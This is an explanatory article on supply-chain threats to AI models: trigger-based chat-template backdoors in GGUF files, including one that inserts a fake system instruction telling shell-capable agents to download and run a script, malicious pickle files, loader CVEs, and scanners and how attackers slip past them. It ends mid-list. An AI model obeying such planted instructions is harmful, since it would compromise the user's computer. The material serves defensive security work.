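# Technical integrity of AI models and their software: how tampering, compromised dependencies and hidden telemetry are found

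## What a model release contains and where it can be altered

An AI model has technical integrity if the model and the software around it are what their makers claim. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, usually through a model hub, a public site for sharing models. Hugging Face is the largest. The files in a release are called artefacts, and besides the weights they include others such as a configuration file and a script that formats conversations. Running the model also requires a program to load the weights, which in turn needs packages from other authors. Several people or organisations handle these files and programs before they reach the user, and anyone who tampers with one part can take over the user's computer or change the model's answers.

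Ordinary software has the same weakness, and its developers have worked on remedies for years. They sign releases, record how they built them and let outsiders repeat the build. Model publishers have recently adopted some of these practices, but unevenly.

### One download, many suppliers

A developer wants to run a coding assistant on her own laptop, so she chooses a well-known open model. The maker's published files store each weight in 16 bits, which comes to about 16 gigabytes for a model with eight billion weights. She instead downloads a 4-bit copy, slightly over a quarter of the size, that a volunteer made and uploaded to Hugging Face. She opens it in Ollama, a free program for running models locally, and connects a coding agent to it. The agent passes her requests to the model, then edits files and runs commands based on the model's output.

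This is a common way to use an open model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the format of her copy, across about 180,000 repositories (the folders in which publishers keep their releases). Model makers typically publish the full-precision weights and leave the conversion to the community.

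Programmers call writing a model to a file serialization, and loading it back deserialization. The GGUF format packs a whole release into one file. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* contrasts this with safetensors, a format for plain weights, where a release is a folder of weights and separate settings files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) lists the parts of a GGUF file in order: a header, a table of metadata, a list of the tensors (the blocks of numbers that hold the weights), some padding, and the weights.

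### The layers she relies on

Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 is called quantization. A 4-bit code can take only sixteen values, so the converting software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block next to the codes. When the model runs, each weight comes back as roughly scale × code, a little off its original value. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, list what determines the resulting file:

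- the original weights;
- the recipe, meaning how many bits each tensor gets;
- calibration statistics, which steer the rounding;
- the build of the converting software and the machine it runs on;
- the parts of the file that are not weights.

The volunteer who converts the model usually supplies his own 16-bit version of the weights, his own statistics and the non-weight parts. The developer chose the model for its maker's reputation, but she depends on the volunteer for nearly everything in the file.

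Either of them, or anyone who took over the volunteer's account, could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A coding model with a backdoor might normally write sound code but write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the task.

Altering the chat template is an easier way to achieve the same result. The template is a small script in the file's metadata that turns a conversation into the text the model receives, and it runs before every reply. Anyone who can upload a file can alter the template without changing the weights. Fogel and colleagues built templates altered in this way. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template placed an attacker's instruction at the start of the prompt, before anything the user's own software had put there. Otherwise, it produced the same text as the original. The change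 took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present. The researchers measured no loss without it, so a developer would not notice the change in ordinary use.

That was a laboratory result, but in November 2026 Düzgün found the pattern in the wild, in GGUF models whose templates responded to a trigger phrase by inserting a fake system instruction for any agent with shell access, meaning permission to run commands, to download and run a script. The intended victim is a developer with a coding agent attached. Reading the template on the hub's page first may not protect her, because an uploader can make the page display a clean template while the download contains a different one, according to Pillar Security (2025), the company behind part of the template research. Pillar reported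 this to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, another program for running models locally, and says their replies left the vetting of models to users.

Configuration files mostly list settings, but some loading libraries also use them to decide which code to fetch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes high-severity flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models. A crafted repository could run its own code on the user's machine despite a check meant to block unreviewed code. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0.

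Ollama's developers, or anyone who gained access to their accounts, could also alter the program that reads the file, and the altered program would run with the user's permissions. An outsider can exploit the program without altering it if it already contains a bug that a malformed file can trigger. Security researchers register such bugs as CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) reproduces a typical entry, about llama.cpp, the engine on which Ollama was built. An arithmetic overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF reader could make it read or write memory outside the space reserved for the file. The entry gives the function at fault, a severity of 8.9 out of 10 and the exact code change that fixes the bug.

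*Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a related flaw in Ollama's own loader. If a GGUF file declared more data than it held, the server read on into neighbouring memory, which could contain access keys and other users' conversations. An attacker needed network access to the server, so a laptop that accepted no outside connections was at less risk than a shared machine. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (August 2026) reports ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp that researchers presented at that conference.

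The file format alone is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe to load. Pickle, Python's general serialization format, can run code when a file is loaded, so many developers turned to formats that hold only data. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines loading methods advertised as secure and as providing a complete model in one package. It reports six previously unknown flaws in them, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code.

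Ollama and the coding agent also have dependencies, which are packages by other people that they need in order to run. A dependency's author can ship new code to everyone who installs it, and so can anyone who steals the author's password. A stranger can also publish a malicious package under an inviting name. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) describes packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, that put malware on Windows and macOS machines and redirected AI agents' requests to the attackers' own services. Choosing a GGUF file carefully doesn't protect the developer from this redirection, because her prompts no longer go to the model she chose.

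Ollama can also be altered after installation, because it updates itself and whoever controls the update channel can replace the program and everything it does with the model. CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), from the Polish computer emergency team, reports that in Windows versions 0.12.10 through 0.17.5, the routine for verifying updates returned success whatever it received. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* (2026) explains that an attacker had to compromise the update servers, already have access to the machine, or intercept its traffic with a forged certificate. But automatic updates were on by default. The macOS version did check signatures, so the omission on Windows was avoidable. Ollama's developers merged a fix on 11 May 2026, although Hartmann's *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (2026) noted at the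 time that no release yet contained it.

If the agent also sends some tasks to a hosted model, the developer relies on a machine she cannot inspect. The operator could put a smaller or more heavily quantized model behind the same name, keep her prompts, or change the instructions that precede them. Other programs can also send requests to her own Ollama server. SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent's local model server* describes how a malicious web page could reach the Ollama server behind NemoClaw, an Nvidia tool for AI agents, and add hidden instructions to models that were already installed and that most people would no longer be checking.

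### Authentic, unchanged, safe

Someone who asks whether a model is genuine may be asking about its authenticity, integrity or trustworthiness. Authenticity means that the file came from its stated publisher, and integrity means that it has not changed since its release. Trustworthiness means that the model is safe to use, which requires, among other things, that it works. The usual check, comparing the file's hash with a reference hash, tests only integrity, and only if the reference hash is reliable.

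A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. The developer can compute the hash of her download and compare it with a reference. If the two match, she has the same bytes as whoever computed the reference. The model maker's hashes are for the 16-bit files, so she can't use them to check a 4-bit copy, which has a different hash even if nobody tampered with it. Her reference comes from the volunteer's page instead. If he tampered with the file before uploading it, her download will still match, because the page gives the hash of the tampered file.

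A matching hash shows that a file is an exact copy, but the original may itself be malicious. Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but that one of the files was still available from Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads. The German outlet compared hashes and found that Ollama's file, including its malicious template, was identical to the one in Düzgün's analysis.

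A hash that users record themselves can also fail, because the file may already be malicious when they record it. In two of the five repositories, the uploader had hidden a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that loaders never read. Days later he rewrote the chat templates so that the model would give users the command that unpacked the trojan. Anyone who had recorded the hash of the first upload would have noticed the template change but not the trojan, which was already in the file.

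A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key or identity vouched for a hash. It therefore helps establish authenticity, unlike a hash from an unknown page. In May 2026 HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for removing personal information from text. It copied the original description almost word for word and added a loading script that fetched a program for stealing data. Users had little besides popularity to judge it by, and that was probably false too. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours but notes that the attackers may have inflated the figure. Five of six related repositories had GGUF in their names.

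A signature would give the developer with her 4-bit copy only limited assurance. The maker can sign the original weights, but she does not run those. The volunteer can sign his conversion, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can validly sign a file with a backdoor. To connect the copy with the original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Even then, an honest conversion would carry over any malicious behavior in the maker's own weights.

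A file can also fail the third test without anyone intending harm. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 quantized and full-precision coding models from Ollama's official library and found seven that solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. She rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and each published file matched her rebuild tensor for tensor, so the published files had not been corrupted. The converters had followed a recipe without calibration that did not suit such small models at so few bits. For one model, adding calibration statistics at three of the failing quantization levels raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

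### Harm to the computer and harm to the answers

Malicious code attacks the computer. It can steal passwords or give a stranger remote access, even if the model never answers a question. Tampered weights change the model's answers, for instance by making it write code with a security hole. The weights are only numbers, and a sound loader executes nothing when it reads them. Antivirus software and a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can touch) therefore help against malicious code, but neither can recognize a wrong answer.

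A chat template can be used to run commands on the computer or to alter the model's answers. An earlier flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, let a template run commands, and confining the template in a sandbox is enough to stop that. The backdoors that Fogel and colleagues tested use only ordinary template features, so a fully patched system is still exposed to them. Because the coding agent carries out what the model writes, a tampered answer can become a command on this developer's laptop, and the permissions she gives the agent matter as much as the file she downloads.

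Investigators can use several kinds of evidence. Code analysis shows what loading a file can do to a computer, while scans of hubs give an idea of how much malicious content is in circulation and how much of it scanners miss. Incident reports describe what attackers have actually done, and experiments test what altered weights could do and whether anyone would notice. Cryptographic records help establish who vouched for which bytes, and rebuild tests help check whether a converted file follows from its stated source. Remote tests of a hosted model can indicate whether the operator is running what was promised. Network captures show what the software sends out, and vulnerability records list the known flaws that a given version still has.

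## Code analysis: what can run when a model is loaded

A program has to read a model's files before anyone can use the model, and loading a malicious file may be enough to let an attacker take over the computer. Security researchers look for such flaws by reading the loading program's source code. They follow each value from the file to the place where the program uses it, then build a test file to confirm any flaw they find. A working test file proves that an attack is possible against a particular version of the program, but not that anyone has carried it out. Researchers who find nothing may have overlooked a flaw.

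### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle can save a whole model, including objects of types that the model's developer defined. These types aren't built into Python, so the file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects. Python runs these instructions on a small stack machine, which keeps its working values in a pile and adds or removes them at the top.

Leaving out some bookkeeping, a pickle file that prints a greeting needs seven instructions:

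1. Put the text "builtins" on the stack. This is the name of the module that holds Python's standard functions.
2. Put the text "print" on top of it.
3. Take both texts off, find the function with that name in that module, and put the function itself on the stack. Python calls this instruction STACK_GLOBAL.
4. Put the text "Hello" on the stack.
5. Wrap that text as a list of arguments.
6. Take off the arguments and the function, call the function with them, and put the result on the stack. This instruction is REDUCE.
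7. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack to the program that loaded the file.

"Hello" appears on the screen at step 6, before the loading program has received anything it could check. An attacker only has to replace "print" with the name of a more dangerous function, because ordinary pickle does not limit what STACK_GLOBAL may look up.

A loader can't simply reject the STACK_GLOBAL instruction, because ordinary model files use it too. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary model file with a tampered copy. The ordinary file uses STACK_GLOBAL to find the model's class, the Python code that defines its structure. The tampered copy starts with a few extra instructions that find `exec`, a function that runs any text as Python code, and pass it a command to delete the user's files. The instructions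 for rebuilding the model follow. If the command had no visible effect, the user would get a working model and have no reason to suspect tampering.

### What each format can execute

PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saves its models as pickle files. If the user sets `weights_only=True` when loading a file, PyTorch accepts tensors and simple values such as numbers, and refuses to import anything else. The user then has to get the code for the model's structure separately, and copying it from a stranger carries the same risk.

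Other developers replaced pickle with formats that describe a model as data, often in JSON, a structured text format. These files are easier to inspect, but the loader still has to turn the description into working Python objects. The more kinds of object a description can include, the more the loader has to check.

Digregorio and colleagues classified the first six formats below using each format's official documentation. The last two, which their study did not cover, are common formats for language models.

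| Format | What it stores | What it can execute by design | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pickle | Python objects, including whole models | Any function that Python can import | Nothing, unless the model uses a custom class |
| PyTorch with `weights_only=True` | Tensors and simple values, in a pickle file | Only the steps that rebuild permitted types | The model's code |
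| Keras with `safe_mode=True` | Structure and training settings in JSON, plus weights | Code for the layers that the JSON names, but no code embedded in the file | Definitions of custom layers |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, weights and optional files | Any operation in the graph, including file and network access | Nothing |
| Skops | A scikit-learn model described in JSON | Trusted types, and others that the user approves | A review of unfamiliar types |
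| ONNX | A graph of predefined operators, plus weights | Those operators, and any from added libraries | The original code, to continue training |
| Safetensors | Named tensors | Nothing | The model's code and configuration |
| GGUF | Weights, metadata and usually a chat template | The template, before each reply | A program that supports the model's structure |

TensorFlow's developers warn against loading a SavedModel from an untrusted source. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can inject code through an ONNX file. Casey and colleagues, citing earlier work, list ONNX among the formats that allow this. Digregorio and colleagues consider it unlikely because an ONNX file can only combine operators from a fixed set, unless someone extends the set. Their view is more convincing for ordinary ONNX files because they explain how the limit works.

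### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues examined the five most widely used frameworks in a 2022 survey by Kaggle, a data-science site: TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. They also examined five hubs: Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub. Only Hugging Face documented scans of uploaded models. PyTorch Hub directs the user's program to a GitHub repository, and the program runs the repository's loading code without any automated check.

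Most of the frameworks' developers either openly accepted the risk or left part of the work to the user. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, has a JSON format that contains no code, yet its documentation recommends pickle for users who want to keep all the training settings. Two tools, Keras's safe mode and Skops (a library for sharing scikit-learn models), were presented as offering both security and a complete model in one file. The researchers read the source code of both by hand and found three flaws in each.

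Safe mode exists mainly because of lambda layers, parts of a Keras model that can contain arbitrary Python code. CVE-2025-1550 was a flaw that let a model run code without a lambda layer. A model's JSON file could name an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer, and Keras would call that function while assembling the model. Keras 3.9 fixed this by limiting imports to a short list of trusted modules, most of them its own.

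The researchers then got around the fix using only Keras's own functions. A lambda layer could call an internal function that switched safe mode off, and the file could then load more content without protection. This flaw became CVE-2025-9906. CVE-2025-8747 covers a related way to download files, which a researcher at the security company JFrog had reported independently. Keras's developers responded with stricter checks and a list of forbidden functions.

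Skops lists the unfamiliar types in a file and loads the file only after the user approves them. In two vulnerabilities, the names Skops checked were not the ones it used. In CVE-2025-54412, it checked a module name and a function name together but ignored the module name when it called the function. A file could therefore present a harmless name for approval and run something else. In CVE-2025-54413, a file could start with a permitted object and move from one attribute to the next until it reached Python's functions for running code. Skops 0.12.0 fixed both vulnerabilities.

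The remaining two flaws involved older formats. Keras still accepted models in HDF5, its previous format, but ignored `safe_mode=True` for them without warning (CVE-2025-9905, fixed in Keras 3.11.3). Skops has a function that loads a model to write a description page for it. If the file was not a zip archive, the function switched to a pickle-based loader, whatever the file's extension (CVE-2025-54886, fixed in 0.13.0).

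Google's security team at first declined to fix the HDF5 flaw. It told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, and that "models are code". Keras's developers disagreed and repaired the flaw. Users could not have learned from the documentation that the two groups disagreed about safe mode.

The six flaws show that a data format guarantees little safety if it can describe a wide range of Python objects. Digregorio and colleagues did not search ONNX or XGBoost's JSON format for flaws in the same way, but both formats allow a file to do much less.

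### How users respond to a "safe" setting

The same researchers surveyed people who work with machine learning, recruited through social media and direct contact. They did not tell participants that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Nine of the 53 gave cybersecurity as their main field.

Participants saw four short Python scripts that loaded a shared model, two for Keras and two for PyTorch. The scripts in each pair differed only in their security setting. Participants rated how comfortable they would be running each script, from 1 to 10, and explained any discomfort.

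| Script | Average comfort | Participants worried about arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant, and the increase for Keras was much larger. Thirty-nine participants also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans uploads.

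Some of the added comfort was justified, because both settings block real attacks. The survey also can't isolate the effect of the word "safe", since nobody rated the same setting under two names. The researchers suggest that the name matters, but that participants may also have distrusted the PyTorch option because they had to get the model's code separately.

The PyTorch answers are more worrying. With `weights_only=False`, loading a file can run arbitrary code, yet 25 of the 53 participants did not mention this as a concern. The setting's name does not make this danger clear. The sample is small and not representative, but the participants had experience loading models.

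### Models that need their own code

Some models need code that the library used to load them doesn't contain. A developer who invents a new way for a model to process text has to publish Python code with the weights so that users don't have to write it themselves. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, runs such code if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then has the same access to the computer as the user. The setting is off by default, and some organisations forbid staff to turn it on.

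Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted the repositories that contain code of this kind on five hubs:

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
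| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

They identified most of these repositories by a tag or by typical file names, so the figures measure how many repositories contain such code, not how often users turn the setting on. A small share of repositories can still reach many people. DeepSeek-R1, a prominent open model cited as an example by Siddiq and colleagues, comes with its own Python code.

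The researchers then determined that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files could run during loading, and checked those with four automated tools. The tools raised many warnings, most of which are weak evidence of attacks. Bandit, which looks for risky programming habits, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its warnings concerned a minor habit in error checking. YARA, which searches for known patterns of malware, flagged about 7% of those repositories. More than four-fifths of its matches on Hugging Face were for a 3D-graphics file format, and the researchers did not regard the results as clear evidence of malware.

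Semgrep, another tool for finding insecure code, produced more relevant warnings. It flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories, most often because their code loaded pickle files or other data in an unsafe way. So a user who turns on `trust_remote_code` for a model published in good faith may still run code that loads an unsafe file. Whether an attacker could exploit a particular case depends on where that file comes from, which the tools could not determine.

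None of the five hubs confined custom code to a sandbox when the researchers reviewed them in October 2025. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions before accepting them. PyTorch Hub prompted users to confirm that they trusted a repository.

Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about the setting, most of them on GitHub. Many complaints were about practical problems, such as models failing to load after an update or a cloud service not allowing remote code. Some developers refused to turn the setting on and instead copied or edited the model's files by hand, which left them to maintain their own versions. Others feared malicious code, or wanted Hugging Face to build the model's code into Transformers so they would not have to trust a separate author.

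Some developers mistakenly believed that the setting only let Transformers read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a repository by its hash. Pinning helps if an attacker later takes over the author's account, because the user keeps the earlier code, but it doesn't prevent that code from running. The researchers found these discussions by searching for the setting's name, so they can't say how common such mistakes are among all users.

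### Code that ran with the protection on

A flaw in Transformers put users at risk even if they left `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how an altered configuration file could make the library run an attacker's code. The company disclosed the flaw on 4 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's report that day, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026).

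When Transformers loaded a model, it copied nearly every field from the model's `config.json` file into its own settings, including private settings that only the library was supposed to change. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. If the field named a Hugging Face repository, Transformers treated that repository as a source of faster attention code. It downloaded the repository and imported it as a Python package, which ran any start-up code in the package.

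Transformers' developers had anticipated part of the danger. The library removed the private field when it saved a configuration. When it loaded one, it overwrote a similar public field with the user's own choice but did not check the private field.

According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on computers that had the optional kernels package installed. Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, fixed it. The official entry, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected and doesn't mention the kernels package. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate, because the company identified the change that introduced the flaw. Software that relies on the official entry will also flag versions before 4.56.0.

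*Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) repeats Pluto Security's figure of about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions. That figure greatly overstates the number of people at risk, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and Pluto Security counted only about 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package in the same period. But people who run models on graphics processors are especially likely to have the kernels package, and their machines often hold valuable data and passwords. An assessment attached to the official entry on 26 May 2026 listed no known exploitation.

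Since the repair, Transformers no longer accepts that private field, or a similar one, from a configuration file. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` before it loads attention code from outside Hugging Face's own collection. The second change protects more because it would still apply if an attacker found another way to set the field. Anyone who used an affected version can search the `config.json` files of downloaded models for `_attn_implementation_internal`, which Pluto Security regards as a warning sign in a file from the hub.

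Transformers had another flaw of this type in its code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290*, the library read `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded `config.json` and used it when loading a further part of the model. The author of a malicious model could therefore grant the permission that the user had refused. Rapid7 lists the flaw as *CVE-2026-5241*, and the vulnerability database Vulners lists version 5.2.0 as affected.

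PyTorch's restricted loading also failed. The researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a model file could run commands even with `weights_only=True` set. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces his report, in which he notes that PyTorch's documentation described this setting as safe. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as the first fixed version.

Users who upgraded only to 2.6.0 remained exposed to a later flaw in the same setting. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) reports that in versions before 2.10.0, a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory, which might let an attacker run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* attributes the flaw to PyTorch applying a pickle instruction for filling dictionaries to objects that were not dictionaries, and not properly checking whether the file contained as much data as declared. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists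 the 2.6.0 package in one Debian release as vulnerable.

These settings are worth using because they stop simpler attacks, but it is safer to assume that loading an unfamiliar model may run code. Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated container that holds no passwords and cannot make outgoing network connections. A malicious file that gets past the loader then has little to steal and no easy way to send out what it finds.

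### What safetensors removes and what remains

Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 to stop weight files from running code. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header lists the tensors with their names and data types, and the rest of the file holds their values. The format has no counterpart to STACK_GLOBAL or REDUCE, the pickle instructions that find a function and call it, so a safetensors weight file cannot make the loader run code the way a pickle file can. A bug in the program that reads the file could still cause harm, as with any format.

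Safetensors stores a model's weights but not its structure, so the loader has to get the structure from a configuration file and from code, either in a library or in the model's repository. The attack on Transformers used `config.json` and did not depend on how the publisher had stored the weights. A chat template can also change what the model receives, even when the weights are in safetensors. Converting weights to safetensors preserves any backdoor in them.

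It is hard to tell how widely developers have adopted safetensors. Casey and colleagues, using data from August 2024, found that its use was growing. They started from a list of 996,939 model repositories on Hugging Face but followed only 1,032, all created before safetensors existed and still in use in 2024. They chose this sample to study whether developers changed their habits, so it can't show what share of all models use safetensors. Siddiq and colleagues describe the adoption of safer formats as low in 2026 but give no percentage.

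Hugging Face also offers a tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors and proposes the result to the repository's owner. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 such proposals and found that most developers ignored them. Anyone can request a conversion of a public model, so many owners received proposals they had not asked for. Even when an owner accepts a proposal, the tool adds the safetensors file and the old pickle file can remain beside it. Users benefit only if their program loads the new file.

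## Scans of public hubs: how well scanners work and what they find

A flaw in a loader shows what a malicious model file could do. To find out how many such files a hub contains, researchers run scanners, programs that inspect model files for malicious content, on hundreds of thousands of repositories. These scanners look for code that would attack the computer, not for backdoors in the weights.

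Ordinary antivirus software is little help in detecting malicious models. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, uploaded five known malicious models to VirusTotal, a site that checked them with 64 antivirus products. None of the products flagged any of the models. Scanners designed for model files do better, but they still miss attacks or raise false alarms, depending on how they work.

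### Lists of forbidden functions

The simplest scanners look for the names of dangerous functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses on uploaded pickle files, reads a file's instructions without running them and notes every function they would import. It flags the file if any of these functions is on its list of dangerous ones, such as a function that runs system commands. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, applies the same method to more formats, including those of Keras and TensorFlow.

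Such a list is never complete, because Python has a vast number of add-on packages and many contain a function that can run a command. Nambiar and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding malicious code to two sets of 1,000 harmless models. In the first set, the code came from malicious models that researchers had already collected, and PickleScan and ModelScan both caught every model. In the second, the code ran commands through less familiar packages, and each scanner caught 44 models.

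A scanner can also miss the pickle data altogether. Developers often compress a model file or pack it into an archive, and the loading library unpacks it before reading the pickle instructions. If the scanner can't unpack the same formats, the library will run instructions the scanner never examined.

The lists also cause false alarms, because many of the functions on them have legitimate uses. One is `getattr`, which fetches a part of an object by its name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but developers also use it for ordinary tasks such as getting a layer of a model. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in models on Hugging Face and identified none as malicious.

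Zhao and colleagues built a scanner, MalHug, that also examines what the code does with a suspicious function. It extracts the code and traces where data goes. If the code collects details about the user's computer and passes them to a function that contacts a server, MalHug flags possible data theft. The researchers ran it for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found 91 malicious models among 705,991. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras lambda layers.

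The 91 include proofs of concept, which demonstrate that an attack would work. Nambiar and colleagues say that most of the malicious code in this collection is of this kind. Proofs of concept are not always easy to distinguish from real attacks. One account had uploaded ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings against downloading them, but loading any of them gave a stranger's server control of the user's computer.

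*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents a scanner of the same name that looks still more closely at context. The scanner imitates Python's pickle machine step by step, tracking the stack without executing the dangerous operations. It then selects the steps that matter for security, and an automated analysis assesses whether they make sense as part of rebuilding a model. This approach also let the researchers detect an indirect way of importing functions that existing scanners did not track properly.

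On a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO detected every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, averaged over three runs. The same researchers built the scanner and the collection, so an independent test could give a worse result. DITTO also examines only pickle files. These are still common. Qin and colleagues found them in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

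### Lists of permitted functions

A list of permitted functions also stops attacks that use unfamiliar ones, because the loader refuses anything not on the list. The difficulty is making the list long enough for ordinary models to load. *PickleBall* (2025), by Kellas, Christou and colleagues, describes a tool that derives the list from a library's source code and the definition of a model's class. The tool works out which functions a file has to import and call to rebuild a model of that class. When a user later loads such a model, the tool stops the process if the file calls anything else.

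In its developers' tests, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models but failed to load 51 of 252 harmless ones (20%). According to Qin and colleagues, 36 of the models that failed to load belonged to YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in images. These models need customized functions, or risky ones such as `getattr`, to rebuild some of their parts. Users may well turn the protection off if a legitimate model won't load.

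PickleBall's guarantee also depends on a correct analysis of the library's code. The guarantee covers only the loading of pickle files, which excludes attacks that start when the model receives its first input.

Fickling, a scanner from the security company Trail of Bits, checks imports against a list of trusted ones. In the test by Nambiar and colleagues, it flagged all 2,025 malicious models and all 2,025 harmless ones.

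### Running the model and recording what it does

A scanner can also run the model in isolation and record its system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. An attacker can replace one function with another or hide it in an archive, but code that steals a file still has to open that file, and the scanner can record that call.

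The hard part of scanning is telling an attack from ordinary activity. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) studied the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and counted a model as malicious if it performed any dangerous operation, such as opening a network connection or executing a command. But the libraries that load models can also do these things. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that 84% of the models this method flagged were false alarms.

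Nambiar and colleagues tried to solve the problem with DynaHug, a scanner that learns how ordinary models behave. DynaHug loads a model in a container and counts how often it makes each kind of system call. A classifier trained only on popular models for the same task, such as generating text, then flags unusual counts. In the team's test on text-generation models, DynaHug caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious models and wrongly flagged one of 2,025 harmless ones.

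But when Ali and Case tried DynaHug on the 336 models from the PickleBall evaluation, it flagged all of them, including the 252 harmless ones. They attribute this to the classifier, which was trained on text-generation models and treated models for other tasks, or from other libraries, as unusual. This was a harsh test for a scanner that needs a separate classifier for each task, but DynaHug also flagged a harmless PyTorch model in a later check. The counts vary with the computer and its software, as Nambiar and colleagues note, so a classifier may need retraining wherever someone installs it.

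Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, listed the actions they expected in each phase of a model's use (loading, answering and training). Their scanner, RE-MOAT, flags anything else. They tested it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and on smaller sets of known attacks, and report no false alarms and no misses, counting only behaviour aimed at compromising the computer.

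All these tools can detect only what happens while they are monitoring, so they may miss code that runs only on a certain input or date, or only on another operating system.

### How ModelShield links system calls to a model

Ali and Case designed their own scanner, ModelShield, to find out which system calls the model itself has caused. Loading a single PyTorch file can produce thousands of calls, most of them from PyTorch, other packages or the drivers for the graphics processor. To the operating system they all look alike. ModelShield therefore labels them in several steps:

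1. It works out the model's format and prepares an artificial input, such as a random image, so that it can run the model as well as load it.
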